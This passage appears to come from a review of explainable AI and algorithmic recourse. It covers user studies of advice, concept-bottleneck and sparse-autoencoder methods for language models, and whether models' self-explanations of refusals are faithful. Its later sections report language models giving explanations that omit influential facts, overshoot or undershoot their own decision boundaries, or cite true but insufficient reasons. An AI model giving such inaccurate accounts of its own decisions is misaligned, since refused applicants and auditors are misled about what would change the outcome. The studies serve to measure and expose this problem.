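Kornowicz tested Miller's idea in the last of five groups, comparing it with an unaided group and a group that received only recommendations. Participants in the last group could click to see the SHAP evidence for and against an above-median income, but the model made no recommendation. Their average Brier score was the worst of the five groups, although the differences were not significant. Only 63% opened both sides of the evidence for every person they judged. Like the unused concept edits, this shows that people may not investigate even when they are given a way to do so.

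Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at the kinds of mistakes people make. In their experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with advice that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was similar whether people worked alone, received recommendations or explored evidence without one. To find out how readily people said "yes", the researchers calculated

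c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where H is the share of real themes a person accepted, F is the share of false ones they accepted, and Z converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve. A higher c means that the person demands more evidence before saying "yes".

Recommendations lowered c by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with working alone, while exploring evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. Participants who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias because measuring accuracy alone would miss it.

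Whether the change is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The estimated baseline was 1.16, where 0 means no leaning towards either answer, so people with recommendations were still reluctant to say "yes". A police investigator should worry about a lower threshold for naming a suspect, but a lower threshold might help a radiologist who tends to miss early disease.

### What do applicants do with the advice?

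The participants in all these experiments, including the pretend loan officers, were making decisions. Researchers have mostly asked people subject to decisions what they think of the advice. Budde and colleagues summarise several such studies, which found that people generally consider counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important features, especially after a refusal, but that a counterfactual that doesn't suit their needs can be worse than a list. People also prefer personalised plans and are more satisfied when they can state their preferences.

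This kind of satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice is better. Budde and colleagues note that merely having a say can make a process seem fairer, so an applicant might rate a plan more highly after answering questions that had no effect on it. In another study they cite, people were more willing to accept an automated decision if the recommended change seemed reasonable. How actionable the change seemed was related to acceptance only when its actionability scored low, which suggests that people mainly notice when they can't carry out the advice at all.

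*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) presents a questionnaire that measures how actionable an explanation seems. The researchers state that they haven't tested whether people who give high ratings can actually act on the explanation. Ratings and ability could differ widely, since a loan applicant who can't change the model's prediction might still give a high rating to advice that they could follow but that wouldn't get them the loan.

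*GAM Coach* (2023) studied how 41 crowdworkers in the United States used an interactive recourse tool in a lending scenario, to learn what makes a plan satisfactory and how people find one. The study is useful for designing such tools, but an online session can't show whether someone would spend a year carrying out the plan. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) similarly says that existing methods fall short in assessing how well recourse works for real users.

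*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) deals with a more relevant situation, in which people can improve their qualifications. Judging by its title, its outcomes are engagement and perceived fairness, not whether recourse advice gets someone a loan. None of the recourse studies described here reports following refused applicants until a real lender reconsidered their case, so they can't show how many people would act on the advice, how much money or effort that would take, or how often they would be refused again.

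## Can decisions made by language models be explained and contested in the same way?

Suppose a lender uses a language model to approve or refuse a loan based on the applicant's covering letter. Recourse methods start from a list of features and an action set, and a letter has neither. An attribution method can score the letter's words, but learning that "temporary" counted against them doesn't tell the applicant what to do. They could find a permanent job and write a new letter, or game the model by keeping the same job and calling it "flexible". A sensible action set for free text would therefore contain only letters that the applicant could truthfully write after doing something feasible. Many letters would fit each action, and the model might approve some and refuse others.

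A language model can also write an explanation of its own decision, but that explanation is generated text and is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the decision. This matters legally because the EU's Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied.

Much of the difficulty disappears when the model's input is a table. In *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that classify a row of features after seeing labelled examples in the prompt. Their method queries the model to find changes to the features that would alter its decision. They show that these changes approach the ordinary recourse solution as the number of examples grows.

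### Building concepts into a language model

For free text, one option is to give the language model a concept layer. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, did this for text classifiers in five steps:

1. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
2. A program scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
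3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative, or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
4. The language model and its concept layer learn to reproduce the scores.
5. A linear formula learns to predict the class from the concepts, using as few of them as possible.

The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Ordinary model | Concepts, without step 3 | Concepts, with step 3 |
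|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp review sentiment | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
| News topic | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| Encyclopedia category | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

The correction removes almost all of the accuracy loss, but it also changes what the concepts mean. A favourable review that complains about the price gets a zero for "overpriced", because that concept belongs to negative reviews. The model therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", which builds leakage into the training labels. Crowdworkers rated how well each concept's name fitted the texts that most activated the concept, and gave an average of 4.12 out of 5. That test would do little to expose the problem, since a negative review complaining about prices fits both meanings.

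Sun and colleagues also tested switching off the concept "overpriced". This changed the classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of them did complain about the price, so the edit mostly affected the reviews it should have. But it applies to every review, whereas someone contesting a decision usually wants one misreading corrected in one case.

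A model that generates text needs far more information than a short list of concepts can hold, so Sun and colleagues added unnamed numbers beside the concept layer. To stop the model from relying on those numbers alone, they trained a classifier to predict the concepts from the numbers, and trained the model to make those predictions fail. Raising the value of one concept then produced text of the intended kind 76–95% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 21–69% without this training. The concepts were broad, such as "sport" or "business".

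Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a much larger attempt, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with a concept layer from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated pipeline supplied more than 33,000 concepts. The model's score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder. On average across benchmarks, the model performed within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

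### Finding concepts after training

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts in a language model that already exists. It takes h, the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer, and turns it into a much longer list z, from which it then rebuilds h. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the equations:

z = f(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d),

where f and g are simple fixed functions and training sets the weights W and b. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero for any given text. Researchers then name each entry, or feature, by reading the texts that activate it most. Nobody has to write a list of concepts in advance, which suits free text.

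These features can serve as a bottleneck. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses them this way for predictions about clinical trials. One language model names each feature, and a second tests whether the name can be used to identify the passages where the feature is active. A simple predictor then receives only a yes or no for each feature whose name passed. Names for autoencoder features passed far more often than names for the network's individual neurons. Yes-or-no values leave less room for leakage than unrounded scores would.

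*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) summarises the known weaknesses of these features. An autoencoder can merge a narrow concept into a broader one, leave part of the model's information unexplained, and learn different features when retrained on the same data. The last weakness is a problem for anyone contesting a decision, because two audits of the same model could produce different reasons.

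### Can an edit correct a mistake?

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested both kinds of concept on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. They tried to correct missed hazards by editing the internal values of Steerling-8B and an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. An edit is useful only if it corrects more cases than it makes wrong.

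| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features for hazards set to their usual level in detected cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: strong push along an unnamed direction | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Editing the relevant concepts in Steerling worked no better than editing random ones. Oddly, switching the hazard concepts off worked better than setting them to any other strength on the same scale. The most successful edit in the table used the average difference between Qwen's internal values for detected and missed hazards, but this difference has no name that a doctor could check.

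The study was a hard test for both concept methods. Steerling flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart, and correcting a concept can't give a model an ability it lacks. Basu and colleagues describe Steerling's concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic prose. The autoencoder learned from only the 400 cases. Editing random features in Qwen also changed nothing, so the edits may have been too weak to affect the output. The results show that naming a concept doesn't guarantee that people can use it to control a model's output, but better controls may be possible.

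### Would the decision really have changed?

A person refused by a language model may get an explanation such as "you would have been accepted if your income had been higher". Anyone with access to the model can test that claim by raising the income in the input and running the model again.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this test on seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. One task was to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They collected each model's prediction for every combination of values, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model what would have reversed its prediction, and checked its answer in a new conversation.

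The proposed changes usually worked but were far too large. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but on average it overshot the nearest successful change by 16% to 50% of the largest possible distance, depending on the task. When it had to raise a house's price enough, it set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models often proposed changes that were too small, and their average success rate on an income task fell from 97% to 36%. An applicant might save for years longer than necessary if the suggested change is too large, or be refused again if it is too small.

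*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for large models. Ten open models had to edit film reviews just enough to reverse their own verdict on whether a review was positive. The smallest Llama model succeeded 3% of the time and the largest Qwen model 94%, whereas Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with a model's general ability. The tasks probably explain the difference. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" obviously makes a review more positive, but changing a number works only if the model can identify its own threshold. Advice about income or savings is more like changing a number.

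Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to list the decisive words before editing them. The edits then more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but the largest Qwen model's success rate on film reviews fell to 83%. An explanation can therefore become less accurate about the model even as readers find it more convincing.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Either way, a lender can test every proposed change by running it through the model before sending it to the applicant. If a change works but is too large, a program can try smaller ones.

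A model may also reject someone because their profile lacks something. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested small open models by having them choose between short encyclopedia profiles and say what a rejected one was missing. The models then chose again after the rejected profile was given either a sentence supplying the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length. With three models and four candidates, the relevant sentence got the candidate chosen more often. When only one of the two sentences worked, it was the relevant one 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. The difference was not significant with three other models, or with six candidates. Even an irrelevant sentence had more effect on the candidate the model had named than on another one, so a changed decision doesn't by itself prove that the stated reason was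 the real one.

Models also leave influential facts out of their explanations. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which had to match invented clients with financial advisers and name the three client facts that mattered most. The researchers then changed each fact in turn. In 57.6% of the responses, changing at least one unnamed fact altered the recommendation more often than changing the least influential of the three named facts. This standard is demanding because it compares the most influential of 15 unnamed facts with the least influential of three named ones.

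Self-explanations can still be informative. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that these explanations helped people predict how a model would answer altered questions. But an applicant who spends a year making a particular change needs the prediction about that change to be right.

### True reasons that leave people refused

A language model can explain a refusal badly even when the exact reasons for it are known. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied systems in which written rules make the decision and a language model only writes the explanation. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States had assets above $100,000 and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for refusal, but Gemma-4-12B, an open model, mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was true, but a family that reduced its assets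 and reapplied would still be refused because of the home.

Arunkumar V defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever else changes. Leave out of each reason R anything that is part of the request itself, such as the type of student grant, and let C be the facts the explanation cites, with the same exclusion. Changing the facts in C can reverse the decision exactly when

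C ∩ R is not empty, for every reason R.

The explanation must include at least one fact from every reason. The family was refused for two reasons, its assets and its home, so an explanation that mentions only assets fails. In six of the seven rule systems studied, citing any single reason failed in at least 95% of the possible refusals that had several reasons. US lenders' letters could have the same problem, because a letter can list only accurate reasons and still omit another obstacle.

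When a refusal had several possible reasons, explanations from five leading commercial models passed this test 92–99% of the time, while those from small open models passed 23–70% of the time. With four or more separate reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Asking for every applicable rule raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%.

Checking that an explanation's stated reasons are true doesn't show whether acting on it would lead to approval. When Arunkumar V asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to rate the correctness of explanations, its ratings barely separated those that offered a way to approval from those that didn't. When he asked it whether acting on the explanation would lead to approval, it rated an explanation that worked above one that didn't about 97% of the time.

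Passing the test means only that *some* change to the cited facts would work. Arunkumar V also had 13 models address their explanations directly to the applicant, then applied exactly the changes they proposed. These changes led to approval for between 8% and 56% of explanations, depending on the model. Under the three sets of benefit rules, applicants could not reverse 45–86% of the possible refusals with several reasons by changing anything they could reasonably change, so those refusals are fixed predictions.

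He recommends building explanations from the decision rule itself. A lender that receives letters could do this by using a language model only to extract facts, letting the applicant check and correct them, and then applying a model with fixed features. Action sets and audits would work again, and the applicant could dispute a recorded fact instead of an overall impression of their letter. However, anything in the letter without a matching field would no longer count.

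### What should interpretability lead to?

The gap Basu and colleagues found between reading a model's internal values and correcting its output is part of a wider dispute about what interpretability research is for. The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging such research by the decisions it leads to. It calls work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide people towards some goal outside interpretability, through actions they would not otherwise have taken.

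They rate work on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely it specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Switching off "overpriced", for example, scores well on concreteness, but the evidence shows only that predictions changed, not that anyone made better decisions. Validation is essential because the definition alone would also count an insight that led someone to a worse decision.

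Orgad and colleagues object that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, rather than with simpler alternatives such as changing the prompt or training the model further. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which both alternatives often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. By their standard, if telling a model to ignore complaints about price works as well as editing a concept, the edit needs some other advantage, such as being easier to audit.

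The researcher David Bau defended curiosity-driven work in 2025, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that they agree, and that they want the field to track actionability without demanding it of every paper. But they also complain that journals and conferences accept papers with no demonstrated application, and a stricter policy could exclude the work Bau wants to protect. One of their own examples, a 2021 account of how language models store information, supports Bau's argument because it recommended no particular action but later helped others develop methods for editing that information.

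Other researchers would limit the goal to safety, and some worry that interpretability will mainly help developers build more powerful models. Orgad and colleagues prefer a goal that includes both safety and performance.

Their sense of "actionable" is also broader than the one in recourse research, where the person affected by a decision must be able to change it. They list developers, deployment engineers, domain experts, end users, and policymakers or auditors as audiences, but don't list people such as refused applicants separately. Suppose a developer discovers that a lending model relies on postcodes, removes them, and shows that the model's decisions become fairer. That work would score highly on both scales, but an applicant who had already been refused would gain nothing from it unless the lender reopened their case.
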